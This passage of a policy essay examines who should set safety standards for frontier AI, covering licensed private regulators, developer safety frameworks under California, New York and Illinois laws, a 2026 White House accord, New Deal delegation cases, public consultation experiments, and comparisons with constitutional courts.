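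Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature would authorise a government body to license private regulators that are competent and independent of industry. Each regulator would publish safety standards, then audit and certify developers that opt in. The law would protect certified developers from most claims for compensation when other people misuse their models. Developers could lose that protection by breaking the standards, and regulators could lose their licences by, for example, ignoring violations.

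The important difference is who sets the goals. Hadfield and Clark give that job to the government, so their scheme could carry out a legislature's value choice. If parliament set a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen, regulators could compete to measure that help well. In Ball's scheme, private organisations write the safety standards, and the legislature's main decision is to give up some of the public's right to sue. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers fall between the two, because the government would set only minimum requirements.

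Competition between regulators may well produce knowledge, since a regulator with a faster or more accurate test would attract clients. But regulators don't become impartial by competing for the business of the companies they inspect. Issuers of securities paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. An AI developer would similarly prefer a lax test that holds back few safe models, even if it lets through more of the dangerous ones.

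Government monitoring is supposed to prevent this, and it could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent enough to compare one regulator's clients with another's. AI-assisted pandemics would be too rare for that comparison. An independent agency faces the same difficulty under Tucker's conditions. To find out what the private regulators had missed, the government would have to test a sample of models itself, which would require some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

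How the government pays regulators matters too. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market with evolutionary game theory in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). When the government rewarded regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers adjusted to how closely regulators were checking, and regulators had little reason to improve their methods. The researchers recommend that governments reward regulators by default and withhold the reward from any that miss something they should have caught. This result comes from a model rather than a working market, and also assumes that the government can discover what a regulator missed.

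Elected bodies have more formal power to overrule a licensed regulator than to overrule JTC 21. They can change the required outcomes, tighten the conditions for a licence or repeal the scheme, and the licensing agency can remove a particular regulator. But the threat to withdraw a licence is credible only if someone else can take over. If two organisations were able to test frontier models and one lost its licence, its clients would all need the other at once. The government would then have to let those clients operate without supervision, stop their releases or do the testing itself.

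## Standards written by the developers themselves

Licensed regulators would at least be separate from the companies they test. Under a safety framework, a single company chooses which dangers to test for, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results.

Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In most frameworks, the developer names a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes for each an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It then tests new models for these abilities and promises to add safeguards before release if a model has one or the tests cannot rule it out. Some frameworks also describe a point at which work must stop. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model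 would give real help with biological weapons.

A developer can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But it also lets the least careful developer affect how strict the others are.

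### What the state laws require

California was the first state to make these promises enforceable. Its Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developers it covers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects. These include how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages danger from its internal use of a model. The statute sets no threshold for a model's abilities and requires no particular safeguard. The legislators noted in their findings that the major developers already published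 frameworks voluntarily, so the law largely made an existing practice compulsory.

No official has to approve a framework or a change to it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. So it seems a developer could relax its pathogen threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The report due at release must summarise the developer's risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

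A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law fully covers, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but delaying a major release could easily cost a large developer more than a single fine.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that reduced developers' duties. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul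 signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California gave its officials no comparable power. Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor's announcement, republished in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gave two grounds for penalties: failing to submit required reports and making false statements. A developer that broke its own framework and then claimed to have followed it would be making a false statement.

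All three states require developers to publish a framework and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026), but Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit makes it harder for a company to violate its framework unnoticed, but a company with a lenient framework can pass easily.

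### Whether "write your own rule and keep it" authorises the rule

Suppose two companies, A and B, train equally dangerous models. In trials, each model raises the share of novices who complete the key laboratory steps from 2% to 5%. A's framework forbids release if the rise is more than two percentage points, while B's allows a rise of up to five. If both release their models, California can fine A for breaking its framework but cannot fine B, because B kept to its own, looser one.

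Companies that worry about liability therefore have a reason to promise less. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older safety policy. He takes this as proof that a developer will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and use another "for real". That reading is unfriendly, since a company may simply want to keep its legal duties separate from its wider aims. Still, the law gives developers an incentive to keep their most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces.

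Whether the legislature has authorised company A's threshold depends on the version of the tracing requirement. As Kyritsis words it, the unitary legitimation thesis covers only general assignments of rights and duties. Elected legislators enacted the general duty to write a framework and follow it. A's two-point threshold binds only A, so it arguably does not have to be traceable.

Contract law works in a similar way. Legislators authorised people to make binding agreements without approving the terms of each one, and the state enforces millions that no official has read. This is acceptable for a house sale because the buyer and seller bear most of the consequences, but the consequences of a pathogen threshold fall mostly on people who never agreed to it.

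SB 53 thus authorises developers to write their own standards without authorising the content. It satisfies the thesis as Kyritsis words it but not the more defensible version, in which people who answer to the voters make the important value choices. California's legislators did make one such choice when they defined a catastrophe, using the same figures for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. Each developer still decides how high a risk of catastrophe is acceptable and how sure it must be of staying within that limit before a release.

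The legislature could change this with a short amendment that caps the rise in novices' success any framework may allow, or that lets a public office reject frameworks that are too weak. New York's new office might be able to do something similar, depending on how far its rulemaking power extends.

SB 53 does better under the democratic thesis. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and legislators will receive annual summaries of safety incidents. These reports should help legislators judge whether the rules developers write for themselves are good enough, and legislators can still replace those rules.

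### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises not backed by statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

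The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially where it might help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical threats. They should also stop the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
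3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not define how much danger is acceptable. It also names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard points out, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

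On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Since the standards are internal, each company will apparently write its own.

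The accord imposes no legal duties, but it could have legal effects through consumer protection law and negligence claims. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same approach with a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned. Officials would then be giving legal force to a text that Congress never considered.

### Industry codes in the Supreme Court

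The United States has previously given legal force to rules written by an industry. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" covering wages, hours and business practices. Once the president approved a code, it bound the whole trade, including firms that had opposed it, and breaking it was a crime. The president approved more than 500 codes.

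One of these codes covered live poultry in New York City and required buyers to take birds as they came instead of picking the best ones. The Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of letting customers choose, among other violations. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions, partly because Congress had given the president almost no guidance on which codes to approve.

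Chief Justice Hughes also considered whether trade associations could make law because they know the problems of their own industries. He replied that such a delegation was "unknown to our law". Knowledge of the industry is also the main argument for letting AI developers write standards today.

*Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half the miners. The agreement would bind the remaining producers. The Court objected that the law gave some private companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

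Coal producers could in theory refuse to join the scheme, but the law taxed all coal sales at 15% and refunded nine-tenths of the tax to producers that joined, so they paid only 1.5%. The Court held that a company that joins to escape a financial penalty has been compelled to join.

Neither decision invalidates the White House accord, because both limit Congress's power to let others make rules with the force of law, and the accord has no legal force. Its commitments apply only to the six companies that made them, whereas the Schechters faced prosecution under a code they had not chosen. SB 53 also avoids the problem in *Carter Coal*, because each developer writes rules only for itself. In any case, the federal limits on delegation do not apply to state legislatures, although state constitutions have their own limits.

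The cases would matter if Congress ordered every developer to follow whatever standards the six companies agreed at their meetings. Smaller developers would then have to follow rules written by their rivals. Congress could probably avoid this by letting an agency revise or reject the standards, since *Consumers' Research* allows private bodies to make recommendations. It would be harder to judge a law that gave large benefits, such as access to federal contracts, only to companies that joined. *Carter Coal* suggests that such an offer can amount to compulsion, but later courts have given governments much more freedom to attach conditions to money.

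Both cases mainly protected businesses from other businesses. People endangered by a lenient safety standard have a different complaint, because the standard lets a developer put them at risk but doesn't order them to do anything. American law on delegation gives them little help.

Antitrust law may restrict the companies' meetings more than either case does. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The risk depends on what the companies discuss. Agreeing how to audit safeguards looks like ordinary standard-setting, but agreeing to release models less often would restrict supply, as a cartel does.

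### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei called for binding legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build its successors, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Under the proposal, as summarised in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

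Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. He also argues, in passages that thezvi quotes, that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks argued that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. A compliance cost of $10 million a year, for example, would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion and half the revenue of one earning $20 million.

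This is a good objection to rules that apply to everyone, but Anthropic had already proposed exempting small companies. Its June 2026 framework covered only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A firm that adapts a small model for business customers would fall well below those limits. The costs could still discourage a well-funded newcomer about to reach the frontier, and Congress might not keep the exemption.

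Sacks had raised two other objections in September, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The first was that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Whether or not that is fair to METR, it is a reason for a statute to set strict rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest. The second was that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. They can to some extent, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently delayed preliminary training of its next model by six weeks. But a company cannot make its rivals slow down too, which is why Amodei wants a law.

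Writing a proposal does not give Amodei any authority. If Congress debated his plan, amended it and passed it, it would have the same democratic authority as any other statute. The risk of capture comes earlier, when legislators depend on companies for information or campaign money and cannot easily refuse them. The weakening of the RAISE Act after industry pressure is a better example of capture than a published essay that anyone can criticise. The accord, which the administration prefers, leaves companies with more control over their own regulation than Amodei's plan would, because they write the standards, choose their auditors and face no penalty.

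### What developers know and what they stand to lose

The best argument for letting developers write standards is that they know the most about their models. A developer may have tested an unreleased model for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that governments are so far behind on AI that they often don't know what questions to ask. He thinks rules written without the industry's expertise might fail or even do harm.

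Developers can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A developer that finds a new danger in a model can change its tests within a week.

Finally, there may be nobody else to write the standards. No US federal statute sets general safety rules for frontier models, and the EU has not requested standards for them. A developer that waited for legislation instead of writing its own rules would be releasing models without any.

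In the same article, Jeff Hauser, who runs the campaign group Revolving Door Project, replies that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He says that governments should collect as much information as they can from the industry, but that companies exist to enrich their shareholders. A developer that sets its own pathogen threshold is deciding a matter in which it has a financial interest.

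This conflict of interest can distort a threshold even if everyone at the company is honest. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a strict test did less harm than a lax one if missing a dangerous model was more than 18 times as bad as delaying a safe one, or *m* > 18*d*. Suppose the developer bears the full cost of delays, because it loses sales, but only a tenth of the harm from a missed model, because most of that harm falls on other people. The strict test is then in the developer's interest only if

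0.1*m* > 18*d*, which simplifies to *m* > 180*d*.

If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the public is better off with a strict test, even though the developer is better off with a lax one. The developer's staff could therefore face commercial pressure to choose the lax test even if they agreed with outsiders about every fact.

Liability narrows this gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm. Sacks relies on liability when he argues that companies already have strong reasons to be careful. It should work reasonably well for a cyberattack that costs customers a few million dollars, but it works badly for a pandemic, because no company could compensate all the victims, and a bankrupt developer would lose the same amount whether it had caused damage worth ten times its value or a thousand times.

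The arguments for developers therefore support giving them a smaller role than writing the standards. Their knowledge makes their testimony essential, but they can describe a model's abilities without deciding how much danger is acceptable. Their speed is a good reason to let them add safeguards immediately, but not to let them relax existing ones. Self-written rules are justified for now because nothing else exists, as long as companies do not try to prevent an alternative from emerging. Amodei himself argues that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

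### Asking the public

Political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal are sceptical of attempts by companies to overcome their conflict of interest through measures such as letting the public decide. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (2022), they argue that companies may strengthen democratic values such as transparency and accountability, but lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. On this view, a developer that publishes its tests and answers criticism improves the conditions for democratic control but does not provide that control.

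The best-known experiment in public input is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

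The researchers kept statements that had broad support across groups of voters, merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as principles for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The researchers then trained two small models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

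Looking for agreement this way excludes the most contested questions. Voters split over whether a chatbot should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and over whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the researchers left both statements out. That is sensible when training a chatbot, which can do without a position on many subjects, but a pathogen threshold has to be set even if people disagree deeply about it.

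In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots in small groups, questioned experts and then answered a survey. OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views. These projects mostly concerned how AI systems should behave towards users, which is easier to discuss in a weekend than how much pandemic risk to accept.

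*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades such processes by how much power the organisation gives up. Its example concerns rules on AI persuasion, but the scale can also apply to a company's pathogen threshold.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Whether and how to use the advice |
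| 2 | Writes a threshold that applies by default | A veto under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Sets a binding threshold | When to ask the public, and about what |
| 4 | Sets a binding threshold whenever a fixed event occurs, such as the completion of a new model | Which events trigger the process, and how it works |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part | Decisions on other subjects |

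Collective Constitutional AI is at level 1 on this scale. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the exercise in training a publicly released model. The company chose the question, the participants and the clause, so the people consulted had influence but no power to decide.

Higher levels would give the public real power over a company but would not supply popular credentials in Kyritsis's sense, because a thousand people chosen by a company's contractor are not the people as a whole, and no elected body authorised them. Americans on the panel would also set a level of danger for people in other countries. Unless the company's commitment was legally binding, a new chief executive could end the process after an inconvenient result.

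A statute could provide the missing authority, as it would for a lottery that parliament sets up. It would require each large developer to submit its pathogen threshold to a randomly selected panel and make the panel's decision enforceable.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that companies will find democratic processes much cheaper than reacting to new regulation or being broken up under antitrust law. The potential saving may persuade more companies to try them, but it also gives legislators a reason to be wary when a company offers a consultation in place of a law. Legislators could instead commission their own panels and publish the results before voting on a threshold. They would learn how people who have heard the evidence weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of a pandemic, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot measure.

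## Where the comparison with constitutional courts fails

Anyone who wants experts or developers to go on writing AI standards can point to constitutional courts. The argument would run like this:

1. Many democracies let unelected judges set aside statutes that elected legislators have passed.
2. Setting aside a statute is a greater power than writing a technical standard.
3. Democracies can therefore accept unelected authors of AI standards.

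The argument draws on a long debate about constitutional review, a court's power to test legislation against the constitution. Under strong review, judges can set a statute aside, while under weak review the legislature has the final say. If judges have no right to strong review, the first premise shows only that many countries tolerate something they should not.

### Whether judges should have the power

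In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that strong judicial review is wrong for a working democracy. He sees no reason to expect judges to protect rights better than legislators do. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment, after serious debate and without a court compelling it to act. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935. Judges also spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts, which distracts them from the moral question.

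Waldron's other objection is that the procedure of strong review violates political equality. Judges disagree about rights as much as everyone else, and they settle their disagreements by voting. The votes of five judges out of nine can therefore outweigh those of a legislature and the citizens who elected it.

Waldron's case against strong judicial review depends on four conditions. Elections and the legislature must work reasonably well, and so must the courts. Most people must take rights seriously, and they must disagree in good faith about what those rights are. Waldron allows that some countries may need strong review because of legislative failings over sex, race or religion. He does not attack weak review, such as the British system, in which judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but the statute stays in force. He also does not object to courts making officials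 obey statutes.

Robert Alexy, whose view Kyritsis set out to rebut, thinks that judges can represent the people too, by giving reasons for their decisions rather than by following voters' wishes. If the reasons are sound, and enough citizens are able and willing to accept sound arguments, judges speak for citizens as rational people. Alexy calls this argumentative representation and would give it priority over representation through elections. Expert committees could find the idea attractive, since they also claim to follow the best argument.

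Kyritsis responds by asking how good the court's reasons have to be. If they must be correct, their correctness gives the ruling its authority, and representation adds nothing. If they need only be plausible, the standard is too weak, because someone who thinks a ruling on abortion is horribly wrong has no reason to regard it as their own decision just because the judges argued plausibly, and is not irrational to reject it.

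This reply is even stronger against AI experts. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, competent people could argue plausibly for either the strict test or the lax one, so a committee cannot show that it speaks for the public by giving a plausible argument. Nobody could prove one test correct without first deciding how bad it is to miss a dangerous model.

Other accounts of judges as representatives rely on how judges are appointed. The American scholar Christopher Eisgruber argues that Supreme Court justices cannot be radically at odds with public opinion, because an elected president nominates them and an elected Senate confirms them. That argument barely applies to standards committees, since national standards bodies appoint the committees' members, and it does not apply at all to a company's staff.

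Kyritsis thinks courts do not need to represent anyone. He defends review as an independent check that helps keep power from gathering in one place. A government with a large majority might pass a law to silence its critics, and independent judges can refuse to apply it. Waldron could reply that a check does not need the last word. Kyritsis partly agrees. On his account, strong review is one acceptable way to divide power, but a country can be legitimate without constitutional review.

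### Court, committee and developer compared

Even if Kyritsis is right about courts, his defence covers a particular kind of institution. By a court he means a body that typically gives "impartial judgment on specific disputes in accordance with pre-existing law", and he adds that his claim may apply less to courts that differ from this description. Bodies that write AI standards differ from it greatly. In the table, the expert body is JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards.

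| | Constitutional court | Expert standards body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it act only on cases brought to it? | Usually. | No. It drafts general rules when the Commission requests them. | No. It writes and revises its rules when it chooses. |
| Does it apply law that others made? | Yes, though broad clauses leave judges much freedom. | Partly. It fills in a statute's general requirements. | Barely. State laws require a framework but leave most of its content open. |
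| Does it cancel rules or create them? | Mostly cancels them. | Creates them. | Creates them. |
| Is it independent of those affected? | Largely. Judges have secure posts and no stake in the result. | Only partly. Some members work for companies that must follow the standards. | No. The rules apply to itself. |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes, in published judgments. | Not in public. Its minutes are confidential. | Sometimes. California requires it to justify material changes. |
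| Who can overrule it? | Under strong review, usually only those who can amend the constitution. | The legislature, by ordinary statute. The Commission can also refuse to recognise a standard. | The legislature, by ordinary statute. |
| Does it divide power or add to it? | Divides it, by checking the legislature. | Some of each. It limits developers but gives industry a part in making law. | Adds to it. The company already controls the model. |

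Some of these differences weaken the argument only a little. A legislature could require committees and developers to publish their reasons, including dissents. The difference between cancelling and creating rules is also less sharp than it looks. The US Supreme Court requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Congress passed a statute to admit voluntary confessions without the warning, and in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) the Court held that statute unconstitutional. The Court had in effect created a rule for police nationwide and upheld it against Congress.

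Constitutional courts usually review a statute after legislators have debated it, and if they strike it down, legislators can try a different version. But a developer that sets a pathogen threshold often makes the only decision on the subject.

The comparison fails for developers because they are not independent. People can accept a ruling against the majority partly because the judge gains nothing from it. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside when that company comes to court, and a developer setting its own threshold always has that kind of conflict of interest. The comparison fits the academics who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice better, since the AI Office had checked their independence, but they still wrote general rules instead of deciding disputes.

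The last row of the table damages the argument most. Kyritsis's defence works because a court restrains a legislature that holds great power. In frontier AI, the developer holds much of the power that needs checking. It already decides what to build and whom to sell it to, and if it also writes the safety rules, nobody outside the company has restrained it. The closest equivalent to a constitutional court would be an independent body that could stop a developer. A standards committee can partly fill that role, but only to the extent that it is independent of the companies.

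The second premise is also weak. Even if setting aside a statute is the greater power, a right to the greater power does not include a right to the lesser one. For example, a judge may sentence someone to life in prison but may not set speed limits.

### Why standards are easier to overturn

The comparison can also mislead critics of expert rule-making, because Waldron's objection to unelected courts does not apply equally to unelected committees. He objects to judges as the final decision-makers, and those who write AI standards seldom have the final say in law. To overrule the Supreme Court on the meaning of the US Constitution, Americans normally need an amendment, which takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. But Congress could replace a developer's threshold with an ordinary statute.

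People who write AI standards are closer to judges under weak review. Tushnet, in *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, argues that weak review is compatible with leaving constitutional disputes to elected officials, because legislators can answer the court with ordinary legislation. But Tushnet warns that legislators may not have time to do so, and an outdated law can survive long after most people have turned against it. If only a slim majority disagrees with a court, the court's view may prevail even under weak review.

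Tushnet calls these obstacles "burdens of inertia" and sees no principled reason why they should fall on an old law's opponents. Nothing in democratic theory justifies placing them on the opponents of a developer's AI standards either. Yet people who find a developer's pathogen threshold too lax have to get a law passed, while the developer can relax it further without asking anyone.

Coalitions can protect an unpopular rule too. Tushnet imagines two large parties with 40% of the seats each and a small one with 20%, which will join whichever large party supports its programme. Suppose the small party wants developers left alone. Either large party might agree to that in order to govern, and the developers' thresholds would survive even if 80% of voters backed parties that would otherwise tighten them. The legislature could overturn those thresholds at any time, but its failure to do so would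 be weak evidence that it approved of them.

A statute may also come too late. Parliament can change a hiring standard that turns out to be unfair, and employers can reconsider some of the people they rejected. But no statute can retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a pathogen that someone has released. For rules against irreversible harm, the first decision may be final in practice, and Waldron's objection then regains much of its force.

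Even if Congress fails Waldron's conditions, it does not follow that developers should take over. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, so a defender of the developers could argue that it is not in good working order. It may not be, and that would weaken the case against letting courts overrule it. But any replacement still has to suit the task, and developers have a financial interest in the result.

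### Standards that protect democracy itself

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely offered a narrower defence of judges in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely agreed that unelected judges should not impose their own values on the public, but he thought they should step in, like referees, when the political process breaks down. This happens when those in power block the ways voters could replace them, or when a majority systematically denies a minority the protection it gives everyone else.

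Tennessee is a good example of the first kind of breakdown. Its legislature did not redraw electoral districts for 60 years after 1901, although many people had moved to the cities, so a rural vote came to count for far more than an urban one. Legislators who owed their seats to the old map had little reason to change it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge the districts in federal court. Waldron's argument assumes a legislature that can correct serious inequalities of representation, so it does not clearly count against such a ruling.

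Some AI standards could be justified in a similar way. For example, a rule might bar developers from supplying models that impersonate candidates or flood legislators with letters from invented constituents. Politicians who benefit from such tools have a reason not to ban them, just as Tennessee's legislators had a reason to keep their map. An independent electoral commission might therefore be better suited than the legislature to write these standards.

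Ely's argument does not extend far beyond rules of this kind. It applies only where there is a particular reason to distrust elected representatives on the subject, and for most safety thresholds there is none. Legislators are as likely as anyone else to die in a pandemic, for example. A pathogen threshold arguably protects the preconditions of democracy, because a pandemic would stop people from voting, but food supplies and national defence protect them too, and nobody concludes from this that generals should set the defence budget.

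The comparison with constitutional courts also does not support letting developers write AI standards. AI companies lobby legislators and stand to gain or lose from elections, and voters increasingly get political information from their products. A company that decided what its model may do during a campaign would be regulating its own influence on an election in which it has an interest.

### A judge who can only block a release

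In Ely's account, judges stop abuses and leave policy to others. In September 2026, US senators considered giving judges a similarly limited role in AI. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a bill under negotiation that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also hoped to let the government block unsafe models. Federal courts would be involved, and companies could challenge a decision to block a model, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test the companies' products. It was still unclear which precautions would count as "reasonable".

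On 29 September Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Judges could decide whether a particular model broke a standard, but somebody would still have to write the standard, which is the job Warner's bill would have given the board.

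Anthropic circulated the most detailed version in October. Under its draft bill, the government could block a model only if a judge approved and there were an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft defines a catastrophe as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, much the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an independent evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

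This judge would resemble a constitutional court in most important ways. The judge would wait for a case, apply criteria enacted by elected legislators, and have no stake in the result. The arrangement would be more democratic than strong review, because Congress could change the criteria by ordinary statute. Waldron's objection would hardly apply, since the judge would be ruling on a request from officials, not overruling Congress. This is the best remaining version of the comparison, but it doesn't help justify having unelected people write standards, because the judge wouldn't write any.

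If the criteria were vague, the judge could end up setting the standard. "Imminent risk" does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be. Suppose a judge reads it to mean more likely than not. A model with a 60% chance of killing 60 people (36 expected deaths) would be blocked, while a model with a 10% chance of killing 10,000 (1,000 expected deaths) would go on sale. Another judge might read the phrase differently and reach the opposite result. Congress could avoid this by stating how to weigh probability and severity together. The FRONTIER Act is an attempt to do so.

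Judges who can only approve or refuse the government's requests also correct mistakes in one direction. In the example of 1,000 models, the lax test flagged 90 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, and missed 10 dangerous ones. Suppose the government asks a judge to block all 108, and the judge agrees for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average the judge frees 16.2 safe models but also releases 18 dangerous ones. With *m* as the harm from missing a dangerous model and *d* as the harm from delaying a safe one, the judge's involvement reduces total harm only if

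18*m* < 16.2*d*, which simplifies to *m* < 0.9*d*.

A more accurate judge would do better, but even a perfect one could not stop the 10 dangerous models that nobody had asked it to block.

The stronger reason for involving judges is that officials may block models for bad motives, such as punishing a company that has criticised the president. This risk is plausible. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its most advanced models, and the company restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. Whatever the merits of that decision, the draft would require any department to go through the Commerce Department and a judge before suspending a model.

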